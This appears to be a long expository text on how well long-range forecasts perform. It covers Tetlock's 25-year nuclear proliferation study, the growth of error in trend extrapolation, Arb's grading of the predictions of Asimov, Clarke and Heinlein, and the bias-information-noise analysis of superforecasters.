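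Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell faster on borders, where expertise gave no advantage, than on proliferation. In their regressions, error grew by 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 for proliferation. Part of that growth comes from rising base rates. Between the 5-year and 25-year horizons, the base-rate rule's error rose by 0.08 on both subjects. On proliferation, experts' error rose by only 0.03 and non-experts' by 0.05, so both groups did better relative to the rule at 25 years than at five. On borders, forecasters' error rose by 0.09, so they lost some of their lead over the rule.

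Averaging several people's forecasts helped at every horizon, and helped most at 25 years. An algorithm designed to pool the different information people hold was the most accurate way to combine forecasts at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average did slightly better at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialised knowledge still matters at 5 or 10 years, whereas at 25 years people may disagree mostly because of random error, which averaging cancels.

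### How risk should add up over time

The same forecasters gave probabilities for three horizons, so the researchers could check whether each person's answers fitted together. They used the compounding rule that turns a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war into 63% over a century. For an event with the same probability f in each of T independent periods, it gives

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening within five years, and expects its rate to stay constant, should give it a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance within ten years and a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance within 25.

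The forecasters raised their probabilities by an average of 4 percentage points between the 5-year and 10-year horizons, and by another 8 between 10 and 25 years. Their answers differed by an average of 8 points from the compounding formula and 10 from simple addition of the risks. Most people who started at 10% or more ended up too low, as if they had found it hard to move away from their first number. Proliferation experts gave the answers closest to the formula.

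Some of this mismatch may come from the answer sheet, which allowed only steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers told people to round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Someone who believed in a 4% risk over five years would have written 0, and could reasonably have written 20% for 25 years, because 1 − 0.96⁵ is about 18%. But the formula, applied to a five-year answer of 0, gives 0 for 25 years too. A forecaster might also depart from the formula because she expects the risk to change, although Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this explains the results for 1997 to 2022.

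Mistakes in compounding don't always make a forecast less accurate. A forecaster who sets her short-range probability too high and then raises it too little for longer horizons may be nearly right at 25 years because the two errors cancel.

In 1997 the researchers also asked about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, with horizons of up to 100 years. The table compares the average answers with the formula's results when we start from each group's 10-year figure.

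| Horizon | Experts | Formula | Non-experts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The proliferation experts' answers fit the formula well. The non-experts' answers rise much too slowly. The table exaggerates this somewhat because it compounds the group's average risk, which gives a higher figure than compounding each person's risk and then averaging the results.

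No nuclear weapon was used in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the experts' lower probabilities scored better over the first 25 years. Their better record does not change the estimates for 2047 and 2097, because the two groups gave almost the same forecasts at those horizons. A single nuclear war would also have reversed the ranking. If one had occurred before 2007, the experts' average log score would have been 3.21 and the non-experts' 2.63, where lower is better.

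### What the 25-year result can support

All the proliferation events came from three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups answered questions about them, so there were five events among the 42 questions at 25 years. The statistical tests treat each country at each horizon as a separate observation, 126 in all, but the answers about Pakistan at 5, 10 and 25 years are hardly independent. One forecaster explained in 1997 that powerful forces deter most states from building the bomb, and that the worrying exceptions were South Asia and North Korea. The forecasts suggest that most of the experts agreed. Their success may reflect one shared view that turned out to be right, which is impressive but much weaker evidence than 126 separate successes.

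The study has other limits. Participants answered zero 65% of the time and spent only about an hour on the proliferation questions. The samples were small, and the researchers deliberately chose tractable questions. None of the participants was a superforecaster, and those who did well at 25 years had professional knowledge of nuclear weapons. The study therefore shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it didn't test whether winners of short-range tournaments can.

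Tetlock and colleagues describe how two schools of thought would interpret their results. Radical sceptics believe that small accidents change history unpredictably, so any apparent skill at long range must be luck. They can point out that the questions were easy, that the period was fairly calm, and that expertise didn't help predict border changes. Moderate meliorists, who think forecasting can improve within limits, expect to find some predictable subjects among many unpredictable ones. They can cite nuclear proliferation as evidence that long-range forecasting is possible. They can also argue that expertise failed on borders because nobody understands why regions secede as well as engineers understand how to build a bomb.

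The experts' lead held up when the researchers counted only the three countries that went nuclear as hard cases, and when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This partly answers the sceptics' complaint that the lead might have come from easy questions, such as whether Sweden or Brazil would go nuclear, which any newspaper reader could have answered. Luck is harder to rule out with so few events.

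Tetlock and colleagues want sceptics and meliorists to commit to predictions before the next study, so that neither side can explain away every result. Sceptics might expect expertise to have an effect of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and meliorists might expect 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The measured effect for proliferation was 0.40, which is four standard deviations from the sceptics' prediction and 1.3 from the meliorists'. The effect for borders was close to zero, which fits the sceptics' prediction better. The researchers made up these predictions after seeing the results, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't settle the dispute.

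Meliorists could also fit a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extend it. When the researchers did so, the curve still put proliferation experts ahead of someone who answers 50% to every question at 100 years, while border forecasters fell to that level just after 50 years. This comparison is very generous to the forecasters, because someone who always answers with the true base rate never does worse on average than someone who always answers 50%. The curve is also based on only three points from one 25-year period, so it can't show whether the underlying risks will change. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the best forecasters might suffer most from such a change, because their answers stayed closest to a formula that assumes constant risk.

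### How fast the error of a trend grows

People who forecast by continuing a past trend have an advantage because they can calculate how fast their error should grow as the horizon lengthens and check the calculation against many historical series. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals.

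They start from a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. Then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

where μ is the average yearly change and the shocks are random, with a standard deviation of K. A shock has a lasting effect because next year's change starts from wherever this year's shock left the cost.

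The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, and extends that trend for t years. She will be wrong for two reasons:

- New shocks will arrive. Each has a variance of K², so t of them add K²t.
- Her estimate of μ is off, because the past changes contained shocks too. The variance of an average of m changes is K²/m. She repeats the same mistake every year, which multiplies the error by t and its variance by t², so this adds K²t²/m.

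The variance of her forecast error is therefore

K²(t + t²/m)

The table works this out for K = 0.1 and m = 10 years of data. "Typical error" means one standard deviation.

| Horizon | From new shocks | From the estimated trend | Typical error in log cost | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
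| 20 years | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| 50 years | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.73 | 5.7 |

When the horizon is shorter than the period covered by past data, most of the error comes from new shocks and grows roughly with the square root of time. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from misestimating the trend's slope and grows almost in proportion to time. More past data would reduce the error from the slope but not the error from new shocks.

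A forecast with an error this large can still be useful. If a technology's cost has been falling by about 10% a year, the trend puts it at about 14% of today's level after 20 years, and the typical error gives a range from 6% to 29%. The forecaster can be confident that the technology will be much cheaper, even though she can't predict its cost to within a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond reach a similar conclusion about solar panels, giving a probability of roughly 5% that the panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

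To test the formula, they went back to each point in the past and used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast every later year for which they had data. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, with horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as they would in a random walk, after allowing for the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next. This carry-over makes long-range errors larger. A moderate amount (0.5 on their scale, where zero means none) would raise the typical 20-year error in the table from 0.77 to about 1.01.

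The test probably overstates the method's accuracy a little. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount over the whole period. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. But experts also did badly on nuclear power. For decades, their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

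Technologies that improve quickly also tend to be harder to predict. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year in log terms, and K was 0.24. With ten years of data, the formula gives a typical error of about a factor of six after 20 years. Over those 20 years the trend would cut the cost by a factor of about 22,000, so even with an error that large, the broad forecast of a very large fall in cost would still be right.

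*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives the same formula and derives a similar one for forecasts that link cost to cumulative production instead of time. Those forecasts treat future production as known. A real forecaster would have to predict it too, so their errors would be larger.

All of this requires a quantity that people have measured in the same units for years. Farmer and Lafond had difficulty even with television sets, because the sets improved so much while their price fell.

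## The track record of futurists

Most predictions about the distant future concern things that are harder to measure than the cost of a solar panel, such as whether people will live under the sea or whether computers will think. Futurists have published such predictions for generations, and many of the dates they named have passed. A good record would suggest that people can predict some things 30 or 50 years ahead without having won a forecasting tournament, while a very poor one would be a reason to doubt anyone who writes about 2060, including superforecasters.

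### Why old predictions are hard to grade

Muehlhauser investigated futurists' track record because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much it could rely on long-range forecasts, including its own. He found it hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises and listed seven obstacles.

Some old forecasts are fairly easy to check. In 1980, forecasters predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high, and a grader only has to decide whether that is close enough. Vaguely worded forecasts are much harder to grade. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What we now call the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the prediction came true depends on whether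 "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody kept the right figures. In 1967, forecasters expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers who tried to grade this forecast for Muehlhauser found two sources that disagreed substantially. They had to guess, partly because one source counted people from the age of 15.

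Even a complete list of hits and misses would be hard to interpret without the forecasters' probabilities. At most they wrote "possibly" or "likely", which people use for very different degrees of confidence. Some researchers have proposed inferring probabilities from such wording, but Muehlhauser wants to see more tests of the method before he relies on it. There is also usually no baseline to compare the hits with, such as a poll of educated people about the same predictions at the time, or a record of what a simple continuation of the trend would have implied.

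The forecasters may not have been trying very hard to be accurate, either. Many exercises seem to have had no plan to check the forecasts, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent ones ever checked them. If one method turned out to beat another, we wouldn't know why, because the organisers didn't assign people to methods at random.

His last obstacle is that old forecasting exercises may differ from current forecasting. Open Philanthropy's staff knew Tetlock's research, and many had spent hours on calibration training, while a futurist writing in 1964 had neither advantage. So a bad record from the 1960s is weaker evidence against today's superforecasters than against someone who still works the way futurists did then.

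### Grading three science fiction writers

People who doubt forecasts about advanced AI often ask how well earlier thinkers did, and warn against choosing only the ones who became famous for being right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tried to answer the question without that bias. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, who wrote a lot of non-fiction about the future but were famous for their stories.

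He asked the research firm Arb to find and grade the predictions. In about eight weeks its team collected 475 files, covering roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, searched them for predictions by computer and by eye, and hired contractors to help with the grading. They ignored the fiction. A prediction got 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. (Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, later applied this rubric to one of Asimov's articles with a language model, which gave the same score as Arb to seven of ten matched predictions.)

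The team also rated each prediction's difficulty on a scale of 1 to 5:

1. people generally knew it already
2. experts agreed on it
3. speculative, but in line with the trend
4. beyond the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. "Hard" means a difficulty of 4 or 5, and "strictest" means hard predictions purely about technology with a definite date. Karnofsky's hit rate leaves out the ambiguous cases, so the last column counts them as misses.

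| Writer and set | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate, ambiguous as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov, technology | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Asimov, hard | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% | 36% |
| Asimov, strictest | 5 | 1 | 4 | 83% | 50% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke, technology | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Clarke, hard | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
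| Clarke, strictest | 6 | 5 | 2 | 55% | 46% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein, technology | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |
| Heinlein, hard | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 6% |
| Heinlein, strictest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Asimov's best predictions are striking. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

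Clarke foresaw in 1964 that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. But in 1960 he imagined huge factories using thermonuclear power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. Heinlein predicted in one place that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it, along with cancer and tooth decay, so one of his predictions about colds was sure to be right and the other wrong.

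Clarke and Asimov both did slightly better on the predictions the team rated as hard than on the others. Among the others, Clarke got 115 right and 138 wrong, a hit rate of 45%, and Asimov's hit rate was 42%. The difference could be chance, since only 24 of Clarke's hard predictions and 21 of Asimov's got a clear grade. It could also be hindsight, because the graders already knew the outcomes and people seldom call a prediction "prescient" unless it came true.

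Arb's spreadsheet for Clarke shows how much judgement went into the counts. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke listed in one sentence the jobs that the descendants of factory robots would be doing. Arb split that sentence into at least five entries. The graders marked robot undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear plant inspectors as right, and robot companions as wrong. Another team might have counted the whole sentence as one prediction.

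Dates caused a different problem, because most of the predictions had no clear one. The team generally gave these the author's average horizon. Clarke wrote in 1960 that the time would "certainly come" when surgeons could operate on patients a world away. The team assigned this to 1997 and marked it wrong, although Clarke had set no deadline. It assigned the same year to his suggestion that we "may one day" have machines that lay down solid matter in three dimensions. It marked that right, as a prediction of 3D printing, although a claim that something may happen one day can hardly be wrong.

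The predictions about AI in the same file are among the hardest to grade. Clarke remarked that, with the military paying for robots, "we should start worrying about a higher level of values". This counts as right, though the grader called it "almost too vague to mean anything". His prediction that AI would be close to showing the first human-level abilities in 2019 counts as a near miss.

Arb offered $5 for each cell that a reader persuaded it to change, and readers of Karnofsky's article took up the offer on the forum LessWrong. One objected to the grade for Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel would come much sooner than 50 years. The graders had marked it wrong because they took him to mean travel for ordinary people. Arb's data collector replied with the surrounding passage, in which an elderly aunt has retired to the Moon. The reader found his own copy of the book and agreed that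 the context made a difference.

The same reader had more success challenging the rating of Heinlein's prediction that an electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb changed the rating from right to ambiguous, though the reader still thought the prediction was clearly wrong. Another reader asked about Asimov's 1990 prediction that there would be permanent cities in space, supposedly within ten years. The data collector checked the context, found that Asimov had given no such deadline, and removed the prediction from the list of those that had come due.

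Any one correction like these has little effect. Asimov had 52 predictions graded right or wrong, so removing one miss raises his hit rate by about a percentage point. Grading more strictly or leniently overall changes the rate far more, as the last column of the table shows.

### Karnofsky's case that the record is fine

Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein unserious. He thought the three together might be called "mediocre" but not "hopeless". Gavin Leech (2022) similarly concluded in the Arb report itself, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

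Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for "fine", so he judged the predictions by how hard they seemed to him. These writers were making casual remarks, with no probabilities and little reasoning, whereas some of today's AI forecasters have spent thousands of hours on reports, surveyed hundreds of researchers and practised calibration. He argues that if off-the-cuff predictions can come true almost half the time, careful ones should do better. Even if AI forecasts were as poor as Heinlein's, he thinks that would be enough to take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history.

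Several LessWrong readers questioned whether forecasts made with more effort would be more accurate. One guessed that the AI reports would prove somewhat less accurate than the Big Three, because the report writers were partly trying to look respectable. This reader suggested comparing the reports with forecasts from consulting firms and think tanks. Another pointed out that the AI predictions concern much larger changes than almost anything on the list. No one in the discussion had data on either point.

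Karnofsky's conclusion about AI doesn't depend much on the three writers' record. Heinlein got one of 17 hard predictions right, or about 6%. Someone who thinks a 6% chance of transforming the world deserves a lot of attention is reasoning from the size of the change, and would have reached the same conclusion if the three had done somewhat worse. A hit rate of 44% or 6% also doesn't help a reader judge whether the chance of extinction through AI is closer to 0.38% or 3%.

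### A harsher verdict

The well-known futurists on Wikipedia's list did much worse. A reviewer graded their predictions as written and found hit rates of 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 3% for Michio Kaku. Most of the others could not be graded because they had made too few predictions with dates in the past or had worded them too loosely. Alvin Toffler, whose *Future Shock* appeared in 1970, mostly avoided concrete claims, though he expected people to colonise the ocean long before 2000. Gerard O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010.

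These futurists tended to apply one or two large ideas to everything. Kurzweil's was that technological progress accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and would be gaining more than a year within ten years. The gain in the United States at the time was about 0.2 years per year, so his estimate of the current rate was already too high. Toffler said several trends were bound to continue just before they stopped. Neither man gave a range of outcomes with his forecasts. Farmer and Lafond's method would have produced one that widened with the forecast horizon.

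A futurist can also get a trend right and its consequences wrong. Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that telephone lines would get cheaper. From this he wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many lines by 2005, though demand depends on more than price and he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

Pessimists' forecasts were no more accurate. Paul Ehrlich opened a 1968 book by announcing that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. When the famines did not happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Optimists also commonly moved the date without changing their method. Few of them appear to have studied their failed predictions, though quite a few publicized their successful ones.

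For contrast, the reviewer added some people with better records. The software engineer Steve Yegge made nine predictions in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and got about half right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets. Internal memos by Microsoft executives in the 1990s can't be scored because they gave too few dates, but they accurately described how important the web would become. Yegge and the executives knew their subjects in detail and were blunt about their own mistakes, which suggests that deep knowledge and honest review lead to better predictions.

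The evidence for that lesson is weaker than the evidence about failure. The reviewer took the failures from someone else's list but chose the successes from memory of who had been right, which is the kind of selection Karnofsky was trying to avoid. Yegge's horizons were shorter than most of the futurists'. Caplan usually waited for someone to make a rash claim and then bet against it, which is a good way to win bets but won't reveal a big change before it is nearly certain. Detailed knowledge helped the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study but not the specialists on borders, so it probably matters for some subjects and not for others.

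### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the gap comes from how the people were chosen. Karnofsky picked his writers without checking how accurate they had been, but a LessWrong reader argued that they had already been partly selected for accuracy. Science fiction that looks ridiculous a few decades later may not become a classic, so writers with a poor sense of the future could have dropped out before anyone named a Big Three. Another reader pointed out that Asimov had also been a well-known futurologist who discussed the future on television. The Wikipedia list may be skewed the other way, because professional futurists need an audience and the claim that life in 20 years will be much like today doesn't attract one.

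The grading differed too. The harsher reviewer counted near misses as misses and refused to grade anything a futurist said "may" happen. Applied to Arb's counts, the near-miss rule alone lowers Clarke from 47% to 40% and Asimov from 44% to 35%. A strict reader would also overturn some of the "right" grades. But the harsher reviewer agreed that the three writers would still score well above the people on Wikipedia's list. Strictness therefore explains some of the gap, and the rest must come from the people or the kinds of predictions they made.

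Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely depending on how his predictions are graded. An ally of his said that 127 of 147 predictions (86%) were correct or essentially correct, and cited a list on Wikipedia as support. The strict reading of that list produced 4 hits in 59, or 7 in 62 with some doubtful cases included. Two projects in which volunteers graded predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 produced results in between. For his predictions about 2009, Karnofsky reports about as many "true or weakly true" as "false or weakly false". For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one, and 52% of the ratings were "false" rather than "weakly false".

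People dispute how to combine the volunteers' ratings of Kurzweil's 105 predictions for 2019. If we average the ratings for each prediction, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, only three predictions round to "true". But averaging pushes scores toward the middle when raters disagree, and only 32 predictions, or 30%, round to "false". The method understates both his hits and his misses, so 3% isn't a fair hit rate.

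Graders sometimes judge the same evidence differently. A LessWrong reader offered 1899 French illustrations of life in the year 2000 as proof that most people's long-range predictions are comically bad. Another replied that more than half were accurate if you judged the machines by their function and not their appearance.

The remaining disagreement is about what makes a correct prediction impressive. Karnofsky gives credit for being right about things that weren't obvious, and thinks Kurzweil may come to look prescient but early. The harsher reviewer found that the predictions Kurzweil got right were mostly dull, for example that the economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants would be in wide use. A forecaster whose bold predictions fail and whose dull ones come true hasn't shown skill at bold forecasting, even if the overall record is decent. Settling the disagreement would require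 knowing how likely each prediction looked when its author made it, and nobody recorded that.

### The larger studies

Academic studies have graded larger collections of forecasts. In one of the best known, Albright (2002) assessed *The Year 2000*, a book by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 45% of its forecasts proved accurate. Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as claiming 90% to 95% confidence, which would mean at most one forecast in ten should have failed, and judged them grossly overconfident.

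Karnofsky draws a different lesson from the same figure. He sees a pattern of people getting 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right, then looking foolish because they were so sure of them all. In his view, they had some foresight but were poorly calibrated. He may be right, and superforecasters have shown that they can be well calibrated over short periods. But a 45% hit rate shows foresight only if the predictions were unlikely to begin with.

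Karnofsky gives overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% for two other studies, which he knew only from their abstracts. One of them covered forecasts of military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. He says the numbers are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how difficult the predictions were. The whole difference could be due to one group of forecasters making easier predictions.

Muehlhauser tried hardest to overcome these problems. He was impressed by how openly Fye and colleagues (2013) had documented their large study of past forecasts. He paid for a follow-up limited to long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018. The team registered its plan in advance and published its spreadsheet of forecasts and grades. The population forecasts and the vague data storage forecast come from that spreadsheet. Muehlhauser still found it difficult to learn from the results.

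One reason is that he wasn't convinced by either study's estimate of how well random guessing would have done. Random guessing is easy to define when a question has a fixed list of answers, as in Tetlock's early study. It is much less clear what a random guesser would have said in 1964 about automation in 2000, because there is no list of alternatives to pick from, and each way of making one up would give a different baseline.

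### Comparing futurists with superforecasters

Asimov's hit rate of 44% can't be converted into a Brier score and compared with a superforecaster's, because he gave no probabilities and we can't tell how confident he was. If he had been 44% sure of every prediction, his score would be 0.25. It would be 0.31 if he had been 70% sure each time, and 0.46 if he had been 90% sure, which is much worse than answering 50% to everything.

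Converting in the other direction, from probabilities to hit rates, leaves out most of what made superforecasters good. Of the two people who forecast whether 100 national leaders would fall, the one who picked out 20 leaders has a hit rate of 80%, while the one who answered 20% every time has no hit rate because she never predicted that anybody would fall. Forecasters also get no credit in a hit rate for putting a 30% chance on something that everyone else had dismissed, or for correctly saying that something would not happen.

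The two groups also answered different questions, and got them in different ways. Tournament organisers write the questions, check that they can be resolved, and throw out those with obvious answers. Futurists choose their own, which helps them because they can skip whatever they find hard to foresee and fill a book with safe claims. But futurists also have to think of the possibilities themselves, which superforecasters usually don't. For example, someone had to imagine reading a book on a telephone before anyone could ask how likely it was.

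Futurists' hit rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose two futurists each make 50 predictions for 30 years ahead, and each gets 40% right. One named specific inventions that didn't exist yet, and similar claims come true about 5% of the time. The other predicted that things already becoming cheaper or more common would continue to do so, and similar claims come true about 80% of the time.

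| | New inventions | Continuing trends |
|---|---|---|
| How often such claims come true | 5% | 80% |
| Hits expected from 50 claims picked at random | 2.5 | 40 |
| Actual hits | 20 | 20 |
| Compared with random picking | 8 times as many | half as many |

The first futurist did far better than chance. If the 50 predictions were independent, the probability of getting 20 or more right by picking such claims at random would be less than one in a trillion. The second did so badly that she would have been right 60% of the time by always predicting the opposite. A table of hit rates would show them as equals, because both were right 40% of the time.

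A single futurist's average can mislead in the same way. A futurist who makes 20 safe predictions that all come true and 30 bold ones that all fail is also right 40% of the time. Heinlein's record is a little like this. He got 18 of his 43 easier predictions right but only one of the 17 hard ones, so his overall 32% is almost no help in judging how far to trust him on a hard question.

Estimating the base rates now won't fix this. To estimate how often "claims like this one" come true, a grader has to decide which claims are alike, and knowing the outcome affects that decision. Now that everybody owns a telephone they can read documents on, a prediction of one seems much more similar to other claims that came true. Superforecasters' questions had this problem only mildly, because hundreds of other people had answered them at the time, and their answers could serve as the comparison.

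### What a fair contest would need

A fair contest would have futurists and superforecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Some questions should come from the futurists' own claims, rewritten with dates and clear criteria, because the contest would otherwise leave out their ability to think of things that nobody else had considered. Others should come from people outside both groups, so that futurists couldn't keep to subjects they felt sure of. The organisers would also have to include plausible developments that no futurist had predicted, or the superforecasters could guess that some futurist confidently expected each development on the list.

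Everyone would give probabilities, scored by a proper scoring rule. At the start, the organisers would record simple baseline forecasts, such as the continuation of each trend, a base rate where one exists, and the average guess of a group of educated people. Without these, a win by the superforecasters might show only that the futurists did worse than a simple baseline. Graders would not know whose forecast they were grading. To learn why one group won, the organisers would also need to assign training or methods at random, as the Good Judgment Project did.

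Recent writers of AI scenarios have made it somewhat easier to compare their forecasts with those of superforecasters by attaching dates and sometimes probabilities to their claims. It is too late to make that comparison for classic futurists such as Asimov, because superforecasters already know how his predictions for 2014 turned out.

Tetlock's 25-year study met several of these conditions, but its participants were neither futurists nor superforecasters. The Good Judgment Project named its first superforecasters in 2012, so a 25-year forecast made by someone who was already a superforecaster cannot reach its end date before 2037.

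## The argument that short-range skill carries over

Until superforecasters' own long-range forecasts come due, the case for trusting them about distant events rests on an argument from their short-range record:

1. Superforecasters were reliably more accurate than other people on questions that resolved within months.
2. They owed that accuracy to general habits and abilities, which help on almost any subject.
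3. Those habits and abilities still improve forecasts made decades ahead, even about technology without precedent.
4. They improve such forecasts more than a domain expert's knowledge does.

If all four premises are true, superforecasters' forecasts of distant events deserve more weight than domain experts'. Each premise needs its own evidence. Short-range skill may have general causes and still not carry over, just as a sprinter who wins through strong lungs and hard training may lose a marathon to someone who has practised the distance.

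### How much of the lead lasted

Tetlock's two figures for lasting skill, the year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and the 70% of superforecasters who kept their status, are harder to reconcile than they seem. Suppose forecasters' scores follow a bell curve. The average member of the top 2% is then about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, the group should keep 65% of that lead the next year, or about 1.6 standard deviations. That would still be excellent, but only about 27% of the group would reach the top 2% again.

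Part of the gap between 27% and 70% may come from measurement. Superforecasters attempted more questions than most people, so luck had less effect on their averages. Their new teammates and title probably also made them more accurate than they were when the Project picked them. Mellers and her colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the Good Judgment Project's tournament win to five things: finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams, putting the best forecasters in elite teams, and combining the forecasts with algorithms. A superforecaster who answers a question about 2100 alone has only the talent and training.

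Within the tournament's short horizons, the premise that superforecasters were reliably better is about as secure as anything in the field.

### What the skill consists of

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divided forecasting error into three parts to find out where the advantage came from. They illustrate the parts with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and people forecast whether both tosses will land heads. The table adds each forecaster's expected Brier score.

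| Forecaster | Her answer | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 25% | 0.188 |
| Learns the result of the first toss (information) | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.125 |
| Thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 50% or 0%, whatever the real tosses are | 0.250 |

Real forecasters have some of all three, so the researchers had to estimate them from patterns across many questions. In their model, an event happens if the sum of all the signals for and against it, Z*, is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of those signals, Z. Then

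bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The covariance measures how much her reading rises and falls with the truth. On the researchers' scale, information ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect foresight).

They applied the model to the forecasts that people in the Good Judgment Project held 30 days before a question resolved, and left out questions that stayed open for more than 180 days. Untrained individuals had an average Brier score of 0.19 and superforecasters had 0.08 on the 140 questions that both groups answered.

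| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Estimated cut in untrained individuals' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for about a third, and better information for about a sixth. (The effect of changing one of these factors depends on the other two, so the researchers averaged over every order in which the factors could change.) The figure for bias is the least certain, as the researchers put the probability that superforecasters were less biased at 90%, compared with almost 100% for lower noise and for better information.

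"Bias" here means a systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of change, because the researchers coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Change occurred about 20% of the time. Their estimates imply that superforecasters gave it an average probability of about 21%, while untrained individuals gave it about 37%, partly through bias and partly because noise pulls the average towards 50%.

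The large role of noise was a surprise, because the Project had designed its training to reduce bias and earlier writers had praised superforecasters for noticing clues that others missed. Satopää and colleagues think the superforecasters' accuracy came more from discipline. Their model counts overconfidence as noise, so part of this discipline was avoiding forecasts near 0% or 100% unless there was good reason for them. The noise estimate could also include other kinds of error that the model doesn't represent, although the method recovered the right values from simulated data.

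Consistency and restraint don't depend on knowing about Syria or bond yields, so this result supports the premise that the skill is general. The evidence would be stronger if superforecasters also did well at tasks not used to select them.

### Tests outside forecasting

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave superforecasters judgment tasks in two online surveys six months apart. They compared the superforecasters with less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. In some tasks, people stated what probability they understood by phrases such as "almost impossible". Other tasks had a correct answer that people could calculate.

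In one of these, 1% of women aged 40 who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has cancer with probability

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

The table shows how the groups did on some of the tasks.

| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
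|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the breast cancer problem | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Solved a similar problem about HIV tests | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Chose the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declined a test that could not affect the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
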